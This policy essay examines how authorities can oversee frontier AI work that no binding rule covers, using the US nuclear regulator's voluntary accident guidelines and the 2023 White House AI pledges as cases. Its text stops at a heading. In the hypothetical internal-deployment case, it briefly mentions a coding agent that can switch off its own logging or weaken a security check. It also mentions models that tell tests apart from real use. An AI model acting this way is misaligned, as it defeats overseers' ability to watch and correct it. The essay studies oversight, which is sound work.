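# Overseeing risky AI activities that no binding rule yet requires companies to control

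## What regulators can do when no rule applies

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers are the companies that train them. Laws and agreements define "frontier" differently, often by the amount of computing used in training. Whether a frontier model does serious harm depends a good deal on choices its developer makes out of public view: how it tests the model, which staff may use the model and for what, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether it lets outsiders check any of this. A risk-significant activity is an act or omission that materially changes the chance or scale of serious harm.

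Some risky AI activities fall under a binding rule, meaning a statute, regulation, order or licence condition whose breach an authority or court can punish or correct, but many do not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Where no law applies, there are often voluntary commitments, which are promises by a company to do something that no binding rule requires. Governments have gathered a fair number of these. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the White House commitments, a Canadian code of conduct for generative AI, and the commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

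Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models but have no general power to command the companies that make them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The department gave it the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The official page of the center, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The voluntary agreements remain among its tasks.

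### How an activity escapes the rules

In the simplest case, nobody has written a rule. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation takes years to draft and negotiate, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. An authority may also choose not to write a rule, as the US nuclear regulator did with some accident guidelines.

In other cases a rule exists but covers only products released outside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how European, Californian, New York and proposed federal rules treat internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without releasing it. The federal bill they examined, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. Its ban on non-compliant deployment therefore does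 not cover a model that stays in-house, however capable it is.

A threshold can also be too high or measure the wrong thing. Several regimes start from the computing power used to train a model. Developers now get large gains by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, so a model below the threshold may match one above it. Vague wording can create similar gaps. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws in the comparison, attach duties to "extensive" internal use without defining "extensive".

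Finally, an authority may have a rule but no way to check whether companies follow it. Both state laws require large developers to send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries against the data. The Senate bill goes further, since officials could demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. To establish jurisdiction over a company, they would need facts that they cannot compel it to disclose until they have jurisdiction. Nuclear regulators have much less of this problem because their inspectors work at the plants.

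### Five responses to one case

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at the start of April and plans to release it in early June. In the two months between, its engineers use the model as a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks largely on its own. The agent reads the company's private code, runs programs on its servers and edits the software that will train the next model. The engineers use a version that never refuses a request, because refusals slow them down. Kwon and Casper describe all of these features in their account of how internal use can differ from public release. Without any customer noticing, the agent might weaken a security check while repairing something else, a disgruntled employee might use it against the company, or an intruder might copy a model more capable than anything on sale. Assume that no binding rule covers those two months.

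The authority can ignore the matter. This takes no work at the time, and it may be the right choice for a small staff with other dangers to attend to. But it leaves officials uninformed, because a model kept inside a company generates none of the complaints, press coverage or outside research that a product on the market does. Officials would probably first learn of trouble from a whistleblower or when an accident happened.

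A regulator can encourage a practice, which means asking for it or praising it without collecting evidence that it happens. Officials might publish guidance that developers should run their dangerous-capability tests before employees get the model, not only before customers do. This takes a little staff time and risks some embarrassment if officials praise a company that turns out to have done nothing. Afterwards they know what they asked for and perhaps who agreed to it in public, but not whether a particular developer ran the tests.

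Monitoring means regularly collecting information on whether a practice happens, mostly from the company's own reports. Here the developer might report each quarter which models its staff use, with what permissions, and what has gone wrong. The authority now needs people who can understand these reports and somewhere secure to keep them. The reports contain what the company chose to include, and they arrive late. A report on April to June arrives in July at the earliest, a month after the release. Kwon and Casper warn that an internal model can also change substantially between two reports without triggering any disclosure, because engineers may retrain it daily and connect it to new tools while the company classes each change as minor.

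Inspecting means checking a practice directly against a stated standard, either on site or through the authority's own tests. Officials could read the agent's logs in week three, compare its actual permissions with those it is allowed, and try to make it misbehave. They would learn more this way than through any other response, but they would also need the most expertise. Somebody must first write the standard, and the company must agree to the visit if the authority has no power of entry. An inspection in week three provides evidence only about that week. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

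The remaining response is to make a binding rule, for instance that no agent may edit training software until it has passed a given test. This is the slowest and most expensive course. Legislators or officials must decide where research stops and operational use begins, which is difficult because an agent that helps to build its own successor is doing both. A rule that is too broad will burden ordinary experiments, and companies will relabel their activities to avoid one that is too narrow. Even with a rule in place, officials have to monitor or inspect companies to find bad conduct, because the rule only supplies a consequence for it.

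Real arrangements mix these responses. Laws in California and New York make monitoring compulsory by requiring quarterly summaries, but the internal use that the summaries describe stays largely at the company's discretion. It is therefore more useful to label each part of an arrangement "voluntary" or "binding" than to apply one label to the whole.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Companies often write the standard themselves in a safety framework, a published document that lists the abilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

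The company may do the checking itself, or a government institute may take part in pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before customers get it. An outside body may also carry out an external audit, a review of whether the developer's controls exist and work as stated. Because tests cover the model and audits cover the company, a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

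A voluntary testing agreement may leave the company free to ignore a failed test or withdraw. In the two-month case, suppose the developer has agreed to let government testers in, and in week five they find that the agent can switch off its own logging. Under a binding rule they could order the company to stop, but under a bare agreement they can only tell the company, which can carry on anyway. If a rival then announces an early launch, the company can also cancel the remaining tests, and the public may never find out unless the agreement requires notice.

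The first three questions closely resemble the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that others can observe the conduct, that a competent body can make the actor justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the test to six arrangements. It finds that American regulation of AI medical devices meets all three conditions, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before sale and can recall a product afterwards. Rost describes developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest design of the six, and includes them because in practice they govern the most capable systems. Rost notes that these are one analyst's ratings. Bovens's test has no counterpart to the question about withdrawal, presumably because an actor under public authority cannot normally withdraw from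 it.

### The case for leaving it voluntary, and the case against

The obvious argument for voluntary arrangements is speed, since a company can change its testing practice in a week. Companies also know things officials do not, such as what went into training and which problems came up, so they may write better standards. Voluntary practice also allows experiments while the right rule is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues call this uncertainty the evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain protections if a model reaches a certain ability. Companies can adopt these without agreeing on how near the danger is, and lawmakers can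 later borrow what works. To some extent they have, since the same paper finds that such ideas informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York.

Companies may also be more candid with friendly regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork with inspectors of coal mines and nursing homes. They reported that inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tips. Mine safety directors would privately tell an inspector that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted. A safety team at an AI developer might do the same.

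Competition makes voluntary promises harder to keep. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, so companies have the most reason to break a promise when keeping it is expensive. Jonas Schuett argues that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong reason to comply superficially. Developers can also disclose selectively, because the technical knowledge that makes them good authors of standards also lets them decide which facts anyone else sees. A broken promise has no remedy, since the people harmed are often third parties who were never part of the bargain, and no official can order the company to put things right.

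The argument from candour is weaker than it first looks, for a reason Ayres and Braithwaite themselves give. People talked to friendly inspectors partly because they feared punishment and thought cooperating would spare them. An agency that never punishes gives them no such reason to talk. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, but it counts mainly against fixing the content of a safety rule too soon. It is a much weaker reason to leave officials without the information they need to find out what the right rule is.

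### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only under threat and people who trusted persuasion. They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion, escalate if a company exploits it, and return to persuasion once the company reforms.

Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma played over many rounds, in which the company can comply or evade and the regulator can cooperate or punish. Each is tempted to take advantage of the other, yet both do better under lasting cooperation than under lasting conflict. Tit-for-tat often does well in such games. A player using it cooperates first, retaliates when the other side cheats, and forgives when it stops. Braithwaite's fieldwork led to the same advice, though he found that many managers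 did costly things simply because the law said so or because they thought them right. Treating such people as crooks destroyed their goodwill, but others would take advantage of any regulator who presumed them honest. Ayres and Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles's estimate, from American price control in the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to that 5 percent was credible.

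They drew the strategy as a pyramid. Most activity is persuasion, at the broad base. Above it come a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The middle steps matter because an agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts from self-regulation and rises to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. At the top is conventional regulation by command, first with discretionary punishment and then with mandatory punishment. They argue that, paradoxically, a regulator with severe powers can do nearly all its work by persuasion. Braithwaite's later summary, *responsive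 regulation*, adds that a third party such as a union or a citizens' group has to be involved, or money will capture the regulator.

This theory partly suits frontier AI, because a few developers release model after model and the regulator deals with the same firms repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm the regulator will meet only once. But the theory fits poorly in other ways. Tit-for-tat requires the authority to notice when a firm cheats, and in the two-month case it may notice nothing. Escalation also takes time. If the authority sent a request in week one, issued a warning in week four and imposed a fine after a hearing, the model would be on sale before the process ended. Escalation could still work from one model to the next, but only if the authority has stronger measures available. For example, a company that concealed its internal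 use of a model in spring could face closer inspection in autumn.

CAISI's published tasks include agreements, guidelines and evaluations, but no sanctions. That leaves the pyramid for whole industries, where the threat is that politicians will replace self-regulation with something harsher. Ayres and Braithwaite thought such threats could discipline an industry, even when they were partly bluff. But the officials who test the models do not control whether legislators carry out the threats.

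## The US nuclear regulator and voluntary accident guidelines

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has powers that CAISI lacks. It licenses commercial reactors, writes binding rules for them, keeps inspectors at every plant and can penalise owners who break the rules. In the 1990s it nonetheless relied on the industry's voluntary commitments for accident guidelines, and in 2011 its inspectors checked how well the owners had kept those commitments.

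The promises concerned severe accident management guidelines, which are instructions for limiting damage and keeping radioactive material inside the plant once a reactor core is melting. Plant staff use emergency operating procedures earlier, to try to prevent core damage. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) traces both to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators then had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could look up the right response, and the procedures helped little if the necessary equipment had failed. The newer documents have staff check key readings repeatedly, so that the response can include a failed pump once someone has repaired it.

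According to the NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Additional Recommendation*, the guidelines grew out of the agency's 1985 policy statement on severe accidents. Commissioner Baran describes what followed in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015), which collects the commissioners' written opinions on whether to make the guidelines mandatory. In January 1995 the NRC's staff accepted an industry commitment instead of pursuing a requirement. Groups of companies with the same type of reactor drafted generic guidelines. Each owner then promised in writing to produce a version for its own plant, link it to the emergency plan, train staff on it and take account of new findings about severe accidents. Every plant had guidelines by the end of 1998.

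The NRC assessed a few plants in the late 1990s, was satisfied, and began a pilot inspection programme. In 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and rating plants. The staff decided that regular inspection of the guidelines would be inappropriate because they were voluntary and had no basis in regulation, though the lack of a legal duty was arguably a reason to inspect more closely. Inspections stopped until 2011. Lochbaum, who later criticised the NRC from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, taught reactor technology at the agency in 2009 and 2010. He used to open the class on the guidelines by telling future inspectors that they could not inspect them.

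### Where a promise may not replace a rule

The law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, regardless of cost. No regulation defines the phrase, so the commissioners decide case by case what it covers. Travers (1999), in *The Use by Industry of Voluntary Initiatives in the Regulatory Process*, set out the staff's view that the NRC should never rely on industry promises for adequate protection, because they are not requirements. Most participants at a public meeting in Chicago the year before had said the same, including people from industry and environmental groups. All five commissioners agreed, as the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows, and the policy took effect that May.

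Above this floor the NRC can still demand improvements at existing plants, but it must satisfy the "backfit rule". A new requirement has to bring a substantial increase in safety, and the increase has to justify the cost. The 1999 policy let an industry promise stand in for NRC action in this territory, and also where owners needed a common way of meeting rules they were already under. By 2001 the staff had sorted industry initiatives into three types:

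- **Type 1** initiatives help plants meet existing requirements. Owners of boiling-water reactors, for example, ran a joint programme to find and repair cracks in components inside the reactor vessel. If an owner drops out, the NRC can still enforce the underlying requirement.
- **Type 2** initiatives are safety improvements that no rule requires but that might be worth their cost. The accident guidelines belong here, as do precautions for the periods when a reactor is shut down.
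- **Type 3** initiatives gather information or serve the industry's own convenience, such as a shared approach to deciding who may enter a site.

Type 2 initiatives most closely resemble AI developers' voluntary commitments, because an owner that breaks a Type 2 promise does not break any rule.

Travers expected promises to save both sides money. The NRC would issue fewer formal letters, owners would write fewer replies, and earlier contact between them might bring improvements sooner. But Travers warned that acting against an owner who let a promise lapse could take more staff time than enforcing a rule, since the NRC would have to prove that the lapse affected safety. Some commissioners were also uneasy about enforcement. Chairman Jackson asked what would happen with "outlier" plants that never joined an initiative and so had no commitment to break. Commissioner Merrifield wanted a credible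 and predictable response to broken promises, and pointed out that the staff's papers were inconsistent about which legal tool to use.

### Why the NRC abandoned its formal programme

The commissioners asked the staff to turn the policy into a working procedure covering how the NRC would track the promises, inspect whether they were kept and respond to failures, and how the public could take part. The staff published draft guidelines in August 2000. The NRC's *Detailed Discussion of Recommended Improvement Activities*, a staff paper from 2013, describes the replies. Some in the industry thought the procedure would hinder candid conversation with the regulator. A public interest group called the idea a "regulatory retreat" that would replace rules with unenforceable promises and shut the public out. The staff concluded that a largely voluntary process could not work if the people concerned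 were reluctant to use it, and the NRC withdrew the programme in August 2001.

The NRC did not withdraw the 1999 policy. Owners could still offer promises in place of rules, and the agency still had no process for reviewing or overseeing those promises. By the public interest group's own standards, this was worse than the draft it had opposed, which would at least have given inspectors guidance on what to look for.

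### What inspectors found in 2011

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant began on 11 March 2011, the NRC set up a task force to draw lessons from it. At the task force's request, the agency's resident inspectors examined the guidelines at all 104 operating US reactors. They worked through 11 questions about where each plant kept the documents, how it updated them, and how it trained staff to use them. The NRC released the results on 7 June, and ENEWSPF (2011) reprinted them.

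| What inspectors looked for | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Guidelines in the technical support centre, the preferred place for using them | 97% |
| Initial staff training on the guidelines | 92% |
| Guidelines in the control room | 89% |
| Guidelines in the emergency operations facility | 71% |
| Guidelines included in periodic emergency drills | 61% |
| Guidelines included in periodic review and revision procedures | 42% |

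All the plants had guidelines. Their owners did well on most one-time tasks, such as putting a binder in the right room or running a first training course, but worse on recurring ones. Lochbaum reports, for example, that owners periodically retrained staff at only 77 percent of plants, and that at only 75 percent did they revise the guidelines when they modified the plant.

Baran's opinion describes problems at individual sites. At one, the readings at which staff should start using the guidelines had not been revised since 1998, although the owner had since raised the reactor's power and made other changes that affected them. At another, 8 of 33 members of the emergency organisation were not qualified on the guidelines, and two of the four site emergency directors had no training in them. A third site had never fully adopted the original 1990s version and had held no drill since 1998. Lochbaum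 reports that at Watts Bar in Tennessee, the guidelines called for operators to switch on devices that remove explosive hydrogen, but the owner had stopped testing and maintaining those devices and planned to take them out.

These findings concern the upkeep of the guidelines. The inspectors did not test whether a crew could have used them in a real accident, and the task force expressly declined to conclude that the guidelines would have failed.

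The task force could also compare the voluntary guidelines with similar mandatory ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had required plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. According to the NRC staff paper, owners had introduced both programmes well, and some had maintained both. Others had treated the voluntary guidelines so much less rigorously that inspectors would have recorded multiple violations if those guidelines had been mandatory.

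This is better evidence than most comparisons of voluntary and binding regimes because the same companies ran two similar programmes at the same sites. Some doubt about the cause remains, because the required programme was several years younger and inspectors had a legal standard to check it against. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the legal duty from the effect of inspection.

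Nuclear plants also take voluntary precautions for shutdown periods, which inspectors check every time a plant shuts down. Commissioner Magwood wrote in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) that owners had shown they could maintain these precautions well. Magwood was arguing against new oversight at the time, and plants use their shutdown precautions routinely, whereas accident guidelines may go unused for decades. Still, the example suggests that regular inspection can keep voluntary measures well maintained even when no rule requires them.

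### What a notice of deviation can do

Inspectors can issue a notice of deviation when they find that an owner has broken a formal written commitment. The notice records the failure, but it does not allow the NRC to take the enforcement measures it uses against violations, because the owner has not broken a binding requirement.

A notice can have indirect consequences if inspectors also make a "finding". To make one, they must show that the owner fell short of its own standard, that the owner could have foreseen and prevented the failure, and that the failure was more than minor. The NRC then grades the finding by its importance to safety, from green (the lowest) through white and yellow to red, and the grade helps determine how much the NRC inspects the plant. Follow-up inspections in 2011 led to four green findings about the accident guidelines, each at a different site.

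The owner can respond by fixing the problem or by weakening the commitment to match what it already does. If a failure rates yellow or red and the owner is slow to correct it, the NRC can consider imposing a requirement on that plant. If many owners fail, it can consider a rule for all of them. In either case, the NRC has to start the ordinary legal process and meet the burden of proof that Travers described. All of this depends on an inspector noticing the failure, which was unlikely between 2000 and 2011.

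### How a promise can defeat a rule

A promise can also stop the NRC from making a rule at all. In 2004 and 2005 the staff were working on a rule to require backup power for hydrogen igniters at reactors with Mark III and ice condenser containment buildings. The igniters burn off hydrogen during an accident before enough of it collects to explode. While the staff were still calculating the rule's costs and benefits, industry representatives offered to install a rudimentary backup system that relied heavily on manual work by operators. The staff counted this offer in their estimate of how safe the plants would be without the rule. The rule then appeared to add so little at the ice condenser plants that the staff could no longer show a substantial increase in safety or a benefit that justified the cost.

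A simplified formula shows how this happens:

Net value of the rule = V × T × (R₀ − R₁) − C

R₀ is the radiation dose the public can expect each year without the rule, averaged over the small chance of an accident, and R₁ is the expected dose with the rule. Both are measured in person-rem, the dose added up over everyone exposed. T is the number of years the plant will run, C is the cost of the rule, and V is the dollar value of avoiding one person-rem, which the NRC put at $2,000 in 2013. A full analysis would also discount future benefits and count property damage.

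The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an accident that cuts power to the igniters happens once in 100,000 years and exposes the public to 5 million person-rem if the igniters do not work. The expected dose is then 50 person-rem a year. The rule would require an automatic power supply that fails 2 percent of the time, which would reduce the expected dose to 1 person-rem a year. The industry offers a hand-operated generator that fails 10 percent of the time, which would reduce it to 5. The plant has 20 years left, and the automatic supply costs $1 million.

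| | Promise ignored | Promise counted in full |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly dose without the rule (R₀) | 50 person-rem | 5 person-rem |
| Expected yearly dose with the rule (R₁) | 1 person-rem | 1 person-rem |
| Value of the dose avoided over 20 years | $1,960,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost of the rule (C) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Net value of the rule | +$960,000 | −$840,000 |

The rule also fails the separate test of a substantial safety gain when the staff count the promise. Under its guidance in 2013, the NRC looked for a cut of at least one in a million per year in the frequency of large early releases of radiation. If every igniter failure in the example causes such a release, the rule cuts that frequency by 9.8 in a million per year when the staff ignore the promise, but by only 0.8 in a million when they count it.

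Counting the generator is reasonable if it will be there and work. It achieves most of the safety gain and probably costs much less, so an analysis that left it out would make the rule look better than it is. But the second column treats the owner's promise as certain for 20 years. If p is the probability that the owner keeps it, R₀ becomes 5p + 50(1 − p), and the rule is worth its cost whenever p is below about 53 percent. At 80 percent, the rule would still not be worth its cost. The answer therefore depends on how well owners keep promises over decades, which the NRC had no process for finding out. If the owner lets the generator rust in year six, the true expected dose goes back to 50 while the agency's file still lists it as 5.

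The NRC had already let industry practice take the place of a rule at least once. According to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000), the staff had found a rule on shutdown risks justified under older guidelines that gave no credit for industry initiatives. The Commission dropped the rule because it thought existing industry practice was safe enough, and it told the staff to rewrite the guidelines so that such practice could count in future.

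### The staff's 2013 proposal

After Fukushima, the task force argued that industry initiatives should help plants carry out requirements, not replace them. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, Satorius (2013) presented the staff's milder proposal to the commissioners as one of three low-cost improvements, none of which the staff thought necessary to keep reactors safe.

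The staff wanted first to identify the existing Type 2 initiatives that mattered most for safety and to audit those that no current inspection covered. In future, they would count a promise in the baseline only if the industry had documented it well and each owner was highly likely to keep it over time. Owners would also have to tell the NRC if they intended to drop an initiative that the agency had publicly relied on when it decided against a rule. The staff believed that the igniter offer would have counted under this policy only if inspections or reporting verified it.

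They estimated that the NRC would need two staff-years over two years, not counting inspectors borrowed from other work. The industry would spend about $200,000 on audits at six sites. If the duty to report and give notice needed a formal rule, that would take another 3.9 staff-years over three years. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a reactor, but Commissioner Svinicki replied that the NRC had underestimated the cost of earlier regulatory changes by orders of magnitude.

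The staff also considered giving voluntary promises no credit. That would have simplified the analysis and sped up decisions, and it matched the stated position of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. One of its representatives had said in the 1990s that a voluntary initiative should never replace a rule that passes the backfit test. The institute was conceding less than it seemed to, because counting the initiative in the baseline can make a rule fail that test. The staff rejected the stricter option partly because risk estimates are supposed to describe plants as they are, and partly because voluntary action can be faster than regulation. After Fukushima, the industry had begun buying portable emergency equipment while the NRC was still drafting its orders.

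The staff listed an objection to their own plan that had also helped defeat the 2001 programme. Owners might talk less openly with the NRC about safety and propose fewer improvements if each proposal led to inspections. Magwood and Svinicki took this seriously. Svinicki called overseeing voluntary initiatives "oxymoronic" and a step towards regulating best practice, and thought it odd to dismiss what the industry itself said it would do. The concern is plausible, but it was a prediction by companies that stood to gain from avoiding oversight, and neither the staff nor the commissioners gave an example of it happening.

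Three of the five commissioners, Macfarlane, Apostolakis and Ostendorff, supported this part of the staff's plan. Magwood supported only the review of existing initiatives, and Svinicki opposed all of it. The Commission issued its decision in May 2014. Ostendorff wrote the following year that the Commission had upheld the 1999 policy by not objecting to the staff's proposal, so promises could still replace rules wherever adequate protection was not at stake.

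### The vote of August 2015

In April 2015 the staff went further and proposed making the accident guidelines mandatory, as part of a larger rule on events more severe than those a plant's design must withstand. Of the Commission's four members at the time, Burns, Svinicki and Ostendorff voted to take the guidelines out of the rule, and Baran voted to keep them in.

The majority relied on the backfit test. Available estimates put the risk of death from a severe accident so low that no improvement in the guidelines was likely to count as substantial. The staff had therefore argued partly from "defence in depth", the principle of using several layers of protection in case one fails. Svinicki objected that such an unquantified benefit could justify any safety requirement. Burns added that owners had corrected the faults found in 2011 and had been updating the guidelines since.

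Baran replied that the risk figures could not support this conclusion. The staff had no model of what the guidelines achieve, so they had borrowed an analysis made for another rule. That analysis covered only two types of containment and left out some ways a core can melt. The NRC's independent technical advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, agreed that it could not support broad conclusions about all US reactors, although they also thought that a strengthened voluntary initiative might be enough. Baran also found the industry's position odd, because the Nuclear Energy Institute had told the commissioners that a requirement would only make owners do what they were already doing. If so, the requirement would cost almost nothing, and even a modest benefit would justify it.

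Baran had the better argument here, at least on cost. Assuming that owners will fully keep a voluntary commitment removes most of the benefit of a rule requiring the same thing, but it should also remove most of the cost. The rule would still protect against owners breaking the commitment later, and inspectors had found in 2011 that some already had.

Before the vote, the industry had offered to strengthen its promise by having each site file a formal commitment to maintain its guidelines, integrate them with its other emergency procedures, adopt revisions promptly, and control changes to the documents. Burns, Ostendorff and Baran all wanted the Reactor Oversight Process to include periodic checks on the guidelines, and Baran asked for one at least every three years.

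The day after the NRC released the decision, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the agency of letting the industry regulate itself in *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015). Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the group, argued that emergency plans are worthless unless owners maintain and practise them rigorously, and that the NRC's cost-benefit method ignored the true cost of an accident like Fukushima. The group also warned that the agency would have no authority to review the guidelines or issue citations for deficient ones. The NRC could not cite owners for violations, but its inspectors could still record a deviation.

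The guidelines have since depended on the owners' letters. Lochbaum reported in March 2016 that every US plant owner had sent one. In standard wording, the owners say that they expect periodic NRC inspections and accept that the agency will assess any deficiencies through the Reactor Oversight Process, but the wording excludes NRC review or approval of the strategies themselves. According to Lochbaum, the agency made no checks in 2015. Lochbaum also doubted that inspectors could find a deficiency in training or drills if nothing required owners to hold them. The four undertakings that the commissioners listed include neither, although drills were among the weakest points in 2011. The NRC's 2019 final rule on severe events turned its post-Fukushima order on emergency equipment and strategies into a general regulation.

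The letters do provide evidence against the prediction about candour. Owners who had said that oversight would discourage voluntary work agreed to inspections when the alternative was a binding rule, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Voluntary AI commitments will probably decay in the same way. Nuclear plant owners were good at adopting the guidelines but worse at keeping them current, so the number of AI developers that have signed a commitment or published a safety framework is weak evidence of what they will do three years later. The baseline problem also applies to AI, even without a backfit rule. A legislator weighing a bill on pre-deployment testing will hear that the leading companies already test their models, and the more the legislator assumes this testing will continue, the less useful the bill will look.

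The formula itself is poorly suited to AI. Nuclear engineers have decades of failure data and an official price for a unit of radiation dose. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, so officials would have to set R₀ for an AI rule largely by judgement. CAISI also has no equivalent of adequate protection, a level of safety that the law forbids a regulator to leave to voluntary commitments.

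The largest difference is that the NRC already licensed and inspected these plants. It learned the state of the guidelines at 104 reactors less than three months after the accident because its inspectors were already there and had the right to inspect them. It could also have made the owners' promise binding, and the owners knew it. CAISI has neither power. It would also need to check far more often, because a developer may replace its best model several times a year, while accident guidelines can stay broadly accurate for years if nobody alters the reactor.

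## The 2023 White House pledges and whether companies kept them

In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House had no inspectors to check whether the companies kept their commitments, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could send one to a plant. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the pledges.

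### Eight promises in three pages

The full text was three pages long. In two pledges on product safety, companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having people try to make a model do harm, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. In two more on security, they agreed to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses and to protect their unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

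The White House grouped the other four pledges under public trust. Companies promised to mark AI-made audio and images, to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and to study risks to society such as bias. The last pledge was to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help students, workers and citizens adapt to AI.

Some parts of the pledges were fairly concrete, such as the security pledge's call for a programme to detect insider threats and for access to model weights to be limited to staff whose jobs required it. Other parts were so loose that almost any activity would satisfy them, such as where companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children". Even the red-teaming pledge, which named specific dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication, set no minimum amount of testing and no result that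 should stop a release.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, the pledges tied to such models did not apply to a company whose models never surpassed the best of mid-2023. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

No agency was responsible for checking whether companies kept their pledges, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. Only the public reporting pledge required companies to publish evidence of what they had done.

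### Scoring the signatories

Jennifer Wang and three co-authors tried to check from outside the companies whether the pledges had been kept, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025. They turned each of 30 phrases from the pledges into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company had an insider threat programme, and assessed 16 companies on every question, for a total of 480 judgements.

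A company earned a mark only if the researchers found a document it had published by 31 December 2024 showing that it had done what the phrase described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately marked all 480 items, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 items, or 76 percent. The team calls this substantial agreement, but about half of the final marks were yeses, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording.

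The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Pledge | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
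| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any pledge. Excluding those automatic marks lowers the overall average from 53 to about 50 percent. The overall average also depends on the number of questions per pledge, since public reporting counts for seven marks and model-weight security for only three. Weighting the eight pledges equally gives 49 percent.

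The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the paper. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while its detailed tables give Palantir full marks. Either way, this pledge had the worst score, and the discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one point.

Companies did best where a pledge matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered all the dangers the pledge named. No company earned the mark for helping citizens understand the technology.

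The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. The researchers suspect that the July group's existing practices fit the pledges better. If so, their higher scores are weak evidence that signing changed what they did. The study was not designed to measure that effect, since it has no scores from before the pledges and none for companies that never signed.

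### What a low score can mean

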